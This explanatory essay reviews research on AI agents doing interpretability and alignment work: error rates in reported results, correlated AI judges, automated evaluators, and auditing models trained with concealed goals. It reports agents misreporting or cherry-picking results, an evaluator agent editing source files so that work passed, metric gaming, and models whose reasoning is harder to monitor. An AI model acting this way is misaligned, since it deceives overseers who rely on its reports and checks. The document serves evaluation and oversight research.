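Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results to the agents' files by hand. Of these, 53 lacked proper support, although 47 of the 53 numbers did appear in the files, where they referred to something else. One paper reported a baseline model's result as the new method's. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. An automatic check that only looks for the number somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of the unsupported results.

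Agents differ greatly in how often they misreport. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found mismatches between papers and results at a rate of 77% for Kimi Code, 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data, GPT-6 Astra never failed the comparison of paper and code, while six of the nine agents failed it in 56% to 84% of cases. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason to suspect bias. However, OpenAI's agents as a group also scored best with a judge running on Claude Opus 5.5 and with a checker that uses no language model.

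*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the code and raw model calls behind two agent-written papers and found no misrepresented results in the final versions. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Subagents misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught every case.

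### False discoveries at scale

Machines can test far more candidates than people can. If few of the candidates are real, even a good test produces mostly false findings. In the illustrative calculation below, the test passes 80% of real candidates and 5% of false ones.

| Invented case | Real ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 machine candidates, 1% real | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
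| 100 human hypotheses, 30% true | 24 | 3.5 | 87% |
| The machine candidates after a second, independent test | 640 | 247.5 | 72% |

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use Bayes's theorem to analyse false positives from generative AI. For a test like this one, it gives

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass if real) / P(pass if false).

The last factor is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. It raises the odds from 1:99 to 16:99 for the machine candidates and from 30:70 to 480:70 for the human hypotheses. A second independent test multiplies the odds by 16 again, bringing them to 256:99 for the machine candidates.

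The machine search still finds 800 real features, compared with the people's 24 true hypotheses, but nobody can tell which of its 5,750 results are real. The people have an advantage in this example because they start with better candidates. An agent that used earlier research to choose its hypotheses could have the same advantage, and a person who scanned thousands of neurons for patterns would lose it.

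Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a good test's value depends mainly on how rarely it passes false candidates, since it will pass most real ones. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are real, and a strict test passes only 0.1% of the false ones but misses half of the real ones. It would leave 500 real findings and 99 false ones, so about 83% would be right.

Repeated attempts make a false candidate more likely to pass. If it has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. Agents can easily make repeated attempts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all.

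In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) searched SAE features from the small model Pythia-70M for ones that reveal whether a film review is positive, and applied a statistical correction for the large number of tests.

1. Take the 512 most active features.
2. Give each one a "knockoff", an artificial variable that is correlated with the other features in the same way but carries no extra information about the answer.
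3. Train a classifier on the features and knockoffs together, and subtract the weight of each knockoff from that of its feature.
4. Estimate the number of false discoveries from how often a knockoff beats its feature by a given margin, and set the margin so that about 10% of the selected features should be false.

The method selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because a feature for French or for dates would also fail a test about film reviews. The 10% rate is an average over repeated experiments and relies on treating the features' activity as normally distributed, although many are often inactive. The test shows only that the selected features carry information about sentiment. Finding out whether Pythia uses them would require an intervention.

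### When one model proposes, tests and judges

The improvement from 14% to 72% depends on the two tests making different mistakes. This is unlikely when the same language model does all the work. Suppose the model wrongly believes that an attention head copies names. It may choose an experiment that would give the same result under the correct explanation, then read that result as confirmation. When it judges the report, it may find the explanation convincing because it resembles others in its training data. Because the same mistaken belief affected every stage, the extra approvals add little evidence.

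Kamitani and Shirakawa use information theory to make a related point. Information about the model passes from the raw data to the report and then to the judge's verdict, and no step can contain more of it than the one before unless new information enters from outside. A judge that only reads the report may notice a contradiction, but it can't strengthen the evidence unless it collects new data, for example by running another intervention. Even then, it may choose a test with the same blind spot.

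Hiring judges from other companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges made from five open-weight models, ρ was 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56. The three together were worth only 1.4 judges. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

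Judging responses is different from judging explanations of a network, but these correlations can show how much the earlier calculation depends on independence. If both tests pass a candidate with probability *p*, the chance that it passes both is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where *p* is 0.05 for false candidates and 0.8 for real ones.

| Correlation between the two tests | Real ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of findings that are right |
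|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 248 | 72% |
| 0.07, as between frontier and open-weight judges | 651 | 577 | 53% |
| 0.56, as between the three frontier judges | 730 | 2,881 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the second test barely improves on the original 14%. The middle row is optimistic because it assumes open-weight judges are as accurate as frontier ones. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

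It is also hard to predict which models will share errors. Hossain and colleagues preregistered a prediction that judges from the same model family, or with the same style of prompt, would share more errors. On their main dataset, prompt style made no difference and judges from the same family shared fewer errors. On a second dataset, judges from the same family shared more errors, as predicted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found stronger correlations between models from the same developer. Both that study and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

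Even a second judge of a different type may miss the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialised decision model. Some of these may not be errors, since the human raters could have followed conventions that nobody had explained to the judges.

### An evaluator that runs the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator for interpretability research that can check more than the written report. MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and has access to the plan, code, data and report. It fills in a checklist in three parts:

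1. **Coherence.** It checks whether the code carries out the plan and whether the conclusions match the results. It also checks that the effects are large enough to matter and that the report includes error bars or significance tests. For research by agents, it checks whether they followed their instructions.
2. **Reproducibility.** It runs the code and looks for errors. The same model then repeats the study in a new session without seeing the original report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the results, which must agree to within 5%.
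3. **Generalisability.** It tests whether the finding holds for another model and for new inputs, and whether any new method works on a similar task. It has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or input, and one success is enough.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research outputs. Ten were agents' replications of known results, such as the indirect-object circuit and modular addition. In another ten, agents investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories from research by people. MechEvalAgent evaluated each output three times, and an item failed if it failed in any run. Three of the paper's authors served as human experts and used the same checklist, with one expert per output.

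| | Agent replications | Agent studies of open questions | Human research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate on the checklist | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Reported uncertainty or significance properly | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and the expert | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time for the expert | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

Overall pass rates were similar, but the problems were different. None of the agents' studies dealt properly with uncertainty. Agents also drew conclusions inconsistent with their own results. In the indirect-object replication, the agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so it favoured the wrong name, but the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In a study of unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

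Missing or inflexible code was more common in the human repositories. One lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open. All the generalisability failures were in human work, partly because people had written code for particular models. The comparison isn't fair, since the people and agents worked on different problems and the agents were told which files to produce.

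MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 issues that the experts had found, plus 51 that they had missed. For example, an agent studying how GPT-2 completes acronyms had calculated its main score from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The replication used the full dataset and got 0.72 instead of 0.66, a discrepancy the experts had not noticed. MechEvalAgent typically took under 30 minutes to check research done by agents and about an hour to check research done by humans.

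The experts found 20 issues that MechEvalAgent missed. In one of them, from a study of multilingual instructions, an agent had presented a value of +0.13 as support for a neuron's role across the whole task, although the value came from a single translation task. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were errors of the same kind.

The figure of 51 needs some caution because a single failure in three runs was enough to count, which gave MechEvalAgent more chances to report a problem than the expert had. It also disagreed with the experts most often about redundant code, which does little harm to a scientific conclusion. Agreement there was only 30% to 40%. The total also depends on how one counts, since the per-project averages in an appendix add up to about 137 additional issues.

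The best evidence for running the code comes from comparing MechEvalAgent with two restricted versions. One read only the final report, and the other could read the code but not run it. Both were poor substitutes for the full system, since their agreement with the experts averaged about 45% and they marked too many items as failures.

### Checking the checker

MechEvalAgent also made some of the mistakes it was supposed to catch. In early trials it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tightened the instructions, which nearly stopped the problem, but it still sometimes changed code it was supposed to copy exactly. They also noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback and to resolve ambiguities in favour of a pass.

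The same model does the original work and the replication, so both may contain the same errors. If the model is wrong about what an ablation should show, it can repeat the mistake and report a successful replication. Chenhao Tan said in the talk that the team did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. Its agreement with three of its creators is some evidence that it works, but comparing it with outside experts would be a better test. Researchers could also plant known errors in sound studies and count how many the evaluator finds.

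Other automated reviewers have similar weaknesses. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that these reviewers inflate the scores of papers written by language models and penalise critical statements. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge mark 30 submissions, it passed 12, while the original judge passed 6. Each judge was consistent with itself, so rerunning either one would not have revealed the disagreement.

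### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis and credits them with three of its most useful findings. One was that attribution patching tended to rank effects in the wrong order near the end of training. This is only one project's account of its own work, but Hossain and colleagues also learned from the clear failure of their registered prediction about model families. An agent could save its prediction and the result that would refute it before running the code.

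Even when a prediction is fixed in advance, an agent can get a false positive by collecting data until the result looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes statistical tests that remain valid when researchers check results repeatedly and adapt their experiments as they go. These tests suit agents better than ordinary significance tests, which assume a fixed amount of data.

In Geng and colleagues' study, testing on new prompts revealed the misranked circuits, even though these prompts were of the same kind as the old ones. Prompts from a different source would be a harder test.

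Random-model controls can expose findings that would look just as good in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

In one experiment, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. It did much better than chance at every layer, but no layer gave significantly better results than 100 random versions of the network. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did. Without the random networks for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that every layer had learned about both sentiment and parts of speech.

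Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048 for a single finding, but 5% of false candidates would still pass. Dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests would require about two million random networks for 100,000 candidates. Automated searches therefore also need a correction such as Enkhbayar's, or a second test on the candidates that pass.

An ordinary program may be a better second check for reporting errors than another language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that matches each number in a paper with the agent's result files and checks whether the surrounding words fit. It then repeats the search with slightly different numbers to see whether the match could be a coincidence. Annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised far more of the correct numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that belonged to something else. The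 program and Claude both approved 52 of the claims that the researchers had not used to tune the methods, and 51 of these were right.

The program approved only about a quarter of all the results, and annotators could trace most of the rest, so a person still has to check the results it doesn't approve. Much of this checking would be unnecessary if agents inserted numbers into their reports directly from the result files. That would not help with a badly designed experiment, because its numbers can still be traceable.

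## Whether people are still needed to choose the questions

An agent can report every number accurately while studying a question that doesn't matter. In the studies of agents described so far, people mostly chose the question. If agents also choose the questions, their findings could become less valuable. People could also end up understanding less about how models work, even if every finding were correct.

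### What could go missing

Interpretability depends on concepts, such as superposition and the induction head, that someone had to invent before anyone could test them. An agent with these concepts from the literature can recognise another induction head, but it may misclassify a new kind of component as a familiar one.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that research by agents could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent sabotages the work. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the same name compares this with aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had many measures of whether the automation met its specification, but according to the comment, it took outside human-factors researchers to introduce concepts such as "mode confusion",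 in which a pilot is mistaken about what the automation is doing.

Agents might also have worse research taste than people (the ability to tell which problems are worth studying and which approaches are promising), and they might overlook anomalies. Zhong and colleagues proposed the Pizza algorithm after two predictions of the standard account failed. GLM-5.2, by contrast, got a result that should have made it reject its chosen feature, but dismissed the result as negligible.

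All of these would make the findings worse, but people could lose understanding even when the findings are correct. Suppose an agent correctly works out what makes a model refuse some requests and not others, and another agent uses the explanation to fix a fault. The research has succeeded, but perhaps no person understands how the model does this.

### Agents against 28 researchers

The best evidence that agents can manage without people's ideas comes from research on training safer models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each one, the agents worked as follows:

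1. Four agents survey the literature.
2. Five research agents work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude, checks the code against the paper and against rules such as a ban on using benchmark data.
4. The method trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the model and posts the result where all five agents can see it. They continue for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving.

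For each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculates

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The program takes the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. The mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one.

The agents' best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

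Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten alignment failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the researchers closed 20%.

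The setup favored the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw each score, while the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the agents did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

A second experiment is more relevant to who should supply the hypotheses. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea, which the agents had to try first but could then abandon. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

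However, both groups had read the same literature, most of it presumably written by people, so the experiment shows only that one more human idea added little. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

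The agents could also produce less familiar ideas when they had to. Chen and colleagues added a language model that rejected proposals it didn't consider novel, which raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In Petri, an audit in which a language model invents conversations to provoke the bad behaviour, the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. These results are evidence that agents, and not only people, can depart from the standard approach, although a language model judged what counted as novel.

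### When there is no score to raise

Chen and colleagues made the most important choices before the agents started. They picked the ten failures, found benchmarks for them and checked each benchmark by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses. An agent could then find out fairly quickly whether an idea worked. An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated alignment researchers*, also gave agents a single score to raise. Those agents raised it to 0.97, where 1 meant matching a model trained on correct labels.

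Interpretability has no comparable measure of whether an explanation is right. Label scores can be almost as high for a random network as for a trained one, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent took 45 attempts at rewording a label to gain 2%. With 150 attempts and a leaderboard, agents would probably become very good at writing labels that score well, but those labels might not be more accurate.

Some interpretability tasks have answers that a program can check. One example, from frmsaul's November 2026 LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, is the auditing game, in which investigators look for a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model. frmsaul wants more benchmarks of this kind so that agents can do the work, but argues that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising and interpret surprising results. Chen and colleagues point out a similar gap in their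 own approach, which gives agents nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. Interpretability researchers often hope to find such failures.

### Designing a study and choosing one

The best models are already very good at designing experiments once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models and 24 human experts plan experiments on eight AI research tasks. A separate agent wrote all the models' code so that programming ability wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the score of the best expert attempt with less than half the computing time, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

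Models seem to be worse at choosing questions than at designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science is very different from interpretability, but results from an AI safety benchmark suggest the same pattern.

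*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs agreed on only 53% of preferences before the discussion and, counting only preferences that a researcher felt strongly about, on 68% afterwards. Keeping only comparisons between proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale left 92, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

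Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but it matched the researchers' preference in only 60% of these comparisons. With so few comparisons, each score is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 10 percentage points, and Baig and colleagues found that almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they are among the best models on general tests of agents, so strong general ability doesn't guarantee agreement with these researchers.

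Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 comparisons between proposals written for different research prompts. If these are among the 92 comparisons, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. This bias could push a score below chance, and it might be easier to fix than a general lack of research taste.

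Both the researchers and Fable 5 may also have been capable of better work. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

The researchers' low initial agreement makes it hard to say what "good taste" is. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided expert ratings by giving models the literature up to 2025 and comparing more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models predicted broad directions well but did far worse on concrete approaches. However, this method counts a brilliant idea as a failure if no researcher published it in 2026, even though new concepts are what people worry about losing.

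Even when agents choose their own questions, a sentence or two from a person can strongly influence what they choose. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes 13 trial runs of such a system. In one run, the instructions asked for computer science, and 7 of 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, apparently because the instructions also limited the agent's own resources. After Fujimura removed the request for computer science and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about subjects such as water, food and health. Other instructions also changed between runs, so the added sentence may not be the only cause of the shift.

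Two of Fujimura's runs also produced seven pairs of matching questions, although neither run could see the other. If interpretability teams relied on the same model to choose their questions, they might all neglect the same ones.

### Handing over a good question

Giving agents a good question may still not be enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. It needs no fixed metric, the agents can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

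One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was meant for. For each question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model credits, plus computing time for experiments. The authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

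The agents had more trouble testing hypotheses than coming up with them. Both sets of authors found the hypotheses similar to their own initial approaches, and the persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality. But the agents gave up good hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, objected that the agent had tried only a few signals from inside the model before concluding that no useful ones existed.

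The agents also had access to criticism that could have helped them. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. But the serious objections were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They did not recognize which objections were serious enough that they should start again.

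Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew they were grading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, but the strongest current models might do better. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reduces one of these concerns by grading agents against criteria set by the person who posed the question.

The agents did find a few things that interested the authors. For example, training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely. A researcher could follow up on a result like this, even though the paper reporting it was poor.

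### When experts like the wrong hypotheses

The comparisons with experts assume that experts can recognise a good hypothesis. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and looked for changes in its behaviour during training.

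The researchers got their hypotheses from two automatic sources. In one, language models summarised the game transcripts in stages, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote hypotheses from the summaries. In the other, the researchers ran the transcripts through a different model with an SAE, found features whose activity rose or fell over training, and had a language model label them and group similar ones. For example, features for empires and royal titles went into a group about the agent's habit of talking like Napoleon.

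Three Diplomacy specialists then judged whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether they could easily apply it to new examples. In a separate test, three language models read two short passages and guessed which came from later in training, first without the hypothesis and then with it. A hypothesis passed if it made the guesses significantly more accurate.

| Source | Experts found it helpful | Experts found it easy to apply | Passed the prediction test |
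|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of SAE features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The experts therefore gave their highest ratings to the hypotheses that did worst on the test. But the test put the hypotheses from the summaries at a disadvantage. One of these was that the agent proposes pacts with countries it secretly plans to attack, which is hard to see in a 250-token passage.

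The test was also too easy for the hypotheses from SAE features. For the Napoleon hypothesis, the late passage came from a place where one of the group's features was active, while the early passage was random. A judge who knew the hypothesis would correctly choose the Napoleon passage even if the behaviour had been just as common early in training. Yan and colleagues found a similar average improvement when both passages were random, but they report this check only for the summaries and single features. The result of 26 out of 29 therefore mainly shows that the hypotheses are easy to recognise in text. The evidence that the behaviours changed comes from the features' activity over training.

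Yan and colleagues also put ten hypotheses from the feature groups into the instructions of an untrained agent, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. The reported p-value of 0.006 is consistent with 20 games per condition, but they describe only ten games for each. With ten, the same figures would give a p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

No person wrote any of these hypotheses, so the study can't show whether people would have written better ones. But it suggests that expert approval is a poor way to select hypotheses. This slightly weakens the conclusion of *TASTE*, because a model that disagrees with experts may sometimes be right.

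People were more useful for noticing anomalies. The training gave the agent a small reward for each message it sent, and an SAE feature showed that it had started sending duplicates. While looking into this by hand, the researchers noticed that the agent was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The habit had spread from a rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one. The automatic search had shown the researchers where to look, but they recognised for themselves that the diary entries were odd.

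### Understanding that people can use

Chen and colleagues required a short paper for every method so that a person could understand what the agents had tried. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and reading the papers at 15 minutes each would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so few organisations will want to slow the agents down to a person's reading speed.

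Supervising the work doesn't guarantee understanding it either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research runs by agents at the organisation Arcadia Impact. In one fairly successful run, the researcher in charge knew the task well but missed that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. The team discovered this only when it analysed the logs.

People don't need to understand every finding. If a training method reliably reduces deception, including on new tests, its users can benefit without knowing why it works, as patients do with many drugs. A researcher who reads good explanations from agents might also learn more about models than one who spends months on a single circuit. But people need to understand the findings themselves when they have to decide what to study next, or whether a benchmark still measures what they care about.

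None of these studies measured whether researchers understand models less when agents do the work. A second experiment by Yan and colleagues comes closest, because it tested whether people could use what the machines had found. Thirty-two volunteers judged pairs of passages with and without a hypothesis. Some hypotheses helped a lot. Knowing that the agent increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area" raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. The hypothesis about switching to foreign languages had improved the language models' guesses by 34 points but made people's guesses 28 points worse, partly because several of the pairs they saw contained no example of the behaviour.

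## What automated interpretability adds to the oversight of frontier models

Before a company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), it needs to know whether training has given the model goals or habits that ordinary tests don't reveal. Researchers call the search for these alignment auditing. An auditor can question the model, read its transcripts, search its training data or look at its internal activity. AI agents can now do all of this, but it is less clear how much looking at internal activity adds to the other methods.

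### More transcripts and less written reasoning

People can't read enough to audit frontier models by hand. If a company has a million transcripts of its agents at work and a person needs five minutes for each, reading them all would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Each new version of the model produces more transcripts, and an SAE can add millions of features that someone would have to label and check.

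Language models can do the reading, but they can find a problem this way only if it leaves some trace in the text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that reasoning for signs of deception, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported the same trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It also found that newer models can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

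### Agents that audit models

To test whether an audit works, researchers need a model organism, a model with a hidden behaviour that they already know about. Marks and colleagues made one from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about a fictional academic paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). According to this paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor might easily notice the chocolate, but to succeed they must discover that the model is exploiting what it has learned about errors in reward models.

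In 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave this task to AI agents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent repeatedly questions the model, inspects its internals, forms and tests hypotheses, and submits a report. The agents in the 2025 study could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, including the documents about the fictional paper, but failed with an SAE whose training data lacked those documents.

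The successful SAE may therefore have worked mostly as a way to search for training documents that revealed the hidden goal. That is useful to a company that has the training data, but it is a weaker result than discovering the goal from the model's activity. Such a search also wouldn't help if a hidden goal arose from many harmless-looking documents, none of which states it.

A single model organism is also a narrow test, because an agent could do well on it by luck or because its tools suit that one behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) allows broader testing with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two training techniques with two levels of adversarial training.

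The benchmark's investigator agent talks to a model over several turns, using whichever tools the researchers have enabled, and then predicts the hidden behaviour. Repeating the audits with different tools shows what each tool adds. If the agent identified 20 behaviours by conversation alone and 26 with an SAE as well (invented numbers), the SAE would add six successful audits out of 56.

The most important finding for automation in *AuditBench* is a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce accurate hypotheses about a hidden behaviour but the agent doesn't use them well. Claude Opus 5 had a similar problem in the feature search described earlier, where it often tested the experts' feature but submitted a different one. Researchers who evaluate a tool on its own may therefore overestimate how much it will improve an automated audit.

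### Testing what the inside of a model adds

An interpretability tool can also get credit it doesn't deserve. If a model explains its hidden rule when asked, an agent with access to the model's internals will probably find the rule, but not because of that access. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. They trained 720 models that explain themselves honestly, misleadingly or not at all, to measure what a tool adds in each case.

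They also derived a limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be a set of examples of the model's answers, *V* the model's explanation of them, *W* the tool's output, and *Y* the model's answer to a new input *X*. Then

0 ≤ best accuracy with D, V and W − best accuracy with D and V ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where *I* is the amount of information that the tool's output provides about the new answer beyond what the auditor already has. If an honest explanation gives the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can improve the predictions. The limit allows fairly large gains from little information, however. With only 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), accuracy could rise by up to 10 percentage points.

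The experiment worked as follows:

1. Define a yes-or-no decision with ten inputs, called fields. The three scenarios were buying a car, choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.
2. Generate a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. One policy rule depended on the level of oversight, whether logging was on, and the estimated risk.
3. Fine-tune the small model Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples of the rule, and keep it only if it then follows the rule more than 95% of the time.
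4. For a third of the models, include honest explanations in the training. For another third, include confident explanations that cite entirely different fields. Give the rest no explanations.
5. Show an auditor the model's answers to ten random inputs, and add either nothing, the model's explanations or the output of one interpretability tool.
6. Have GPT-5.1 infer the rule from this material and GPT-4.1 apply the inferred rule to 90 other inputs.

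Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of scenario, tree depth and type of explanation. The table shows how often the auditor correctly predicted the model's answers. Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the answer is to each field. Relevance patching (RelP), a related method, traces the answer back to the fields. The decision-tree program, which is not a language model, uses only the ten examples and takes a vote among the trees that fit them.

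| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Honest explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features with labels | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
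| Decision-tree program, no tool | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the models' explanations of their own behavior were honest, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanations were misleading or missing, the two gradient methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing (which produces attribution graphs) gave no reliable benefit.

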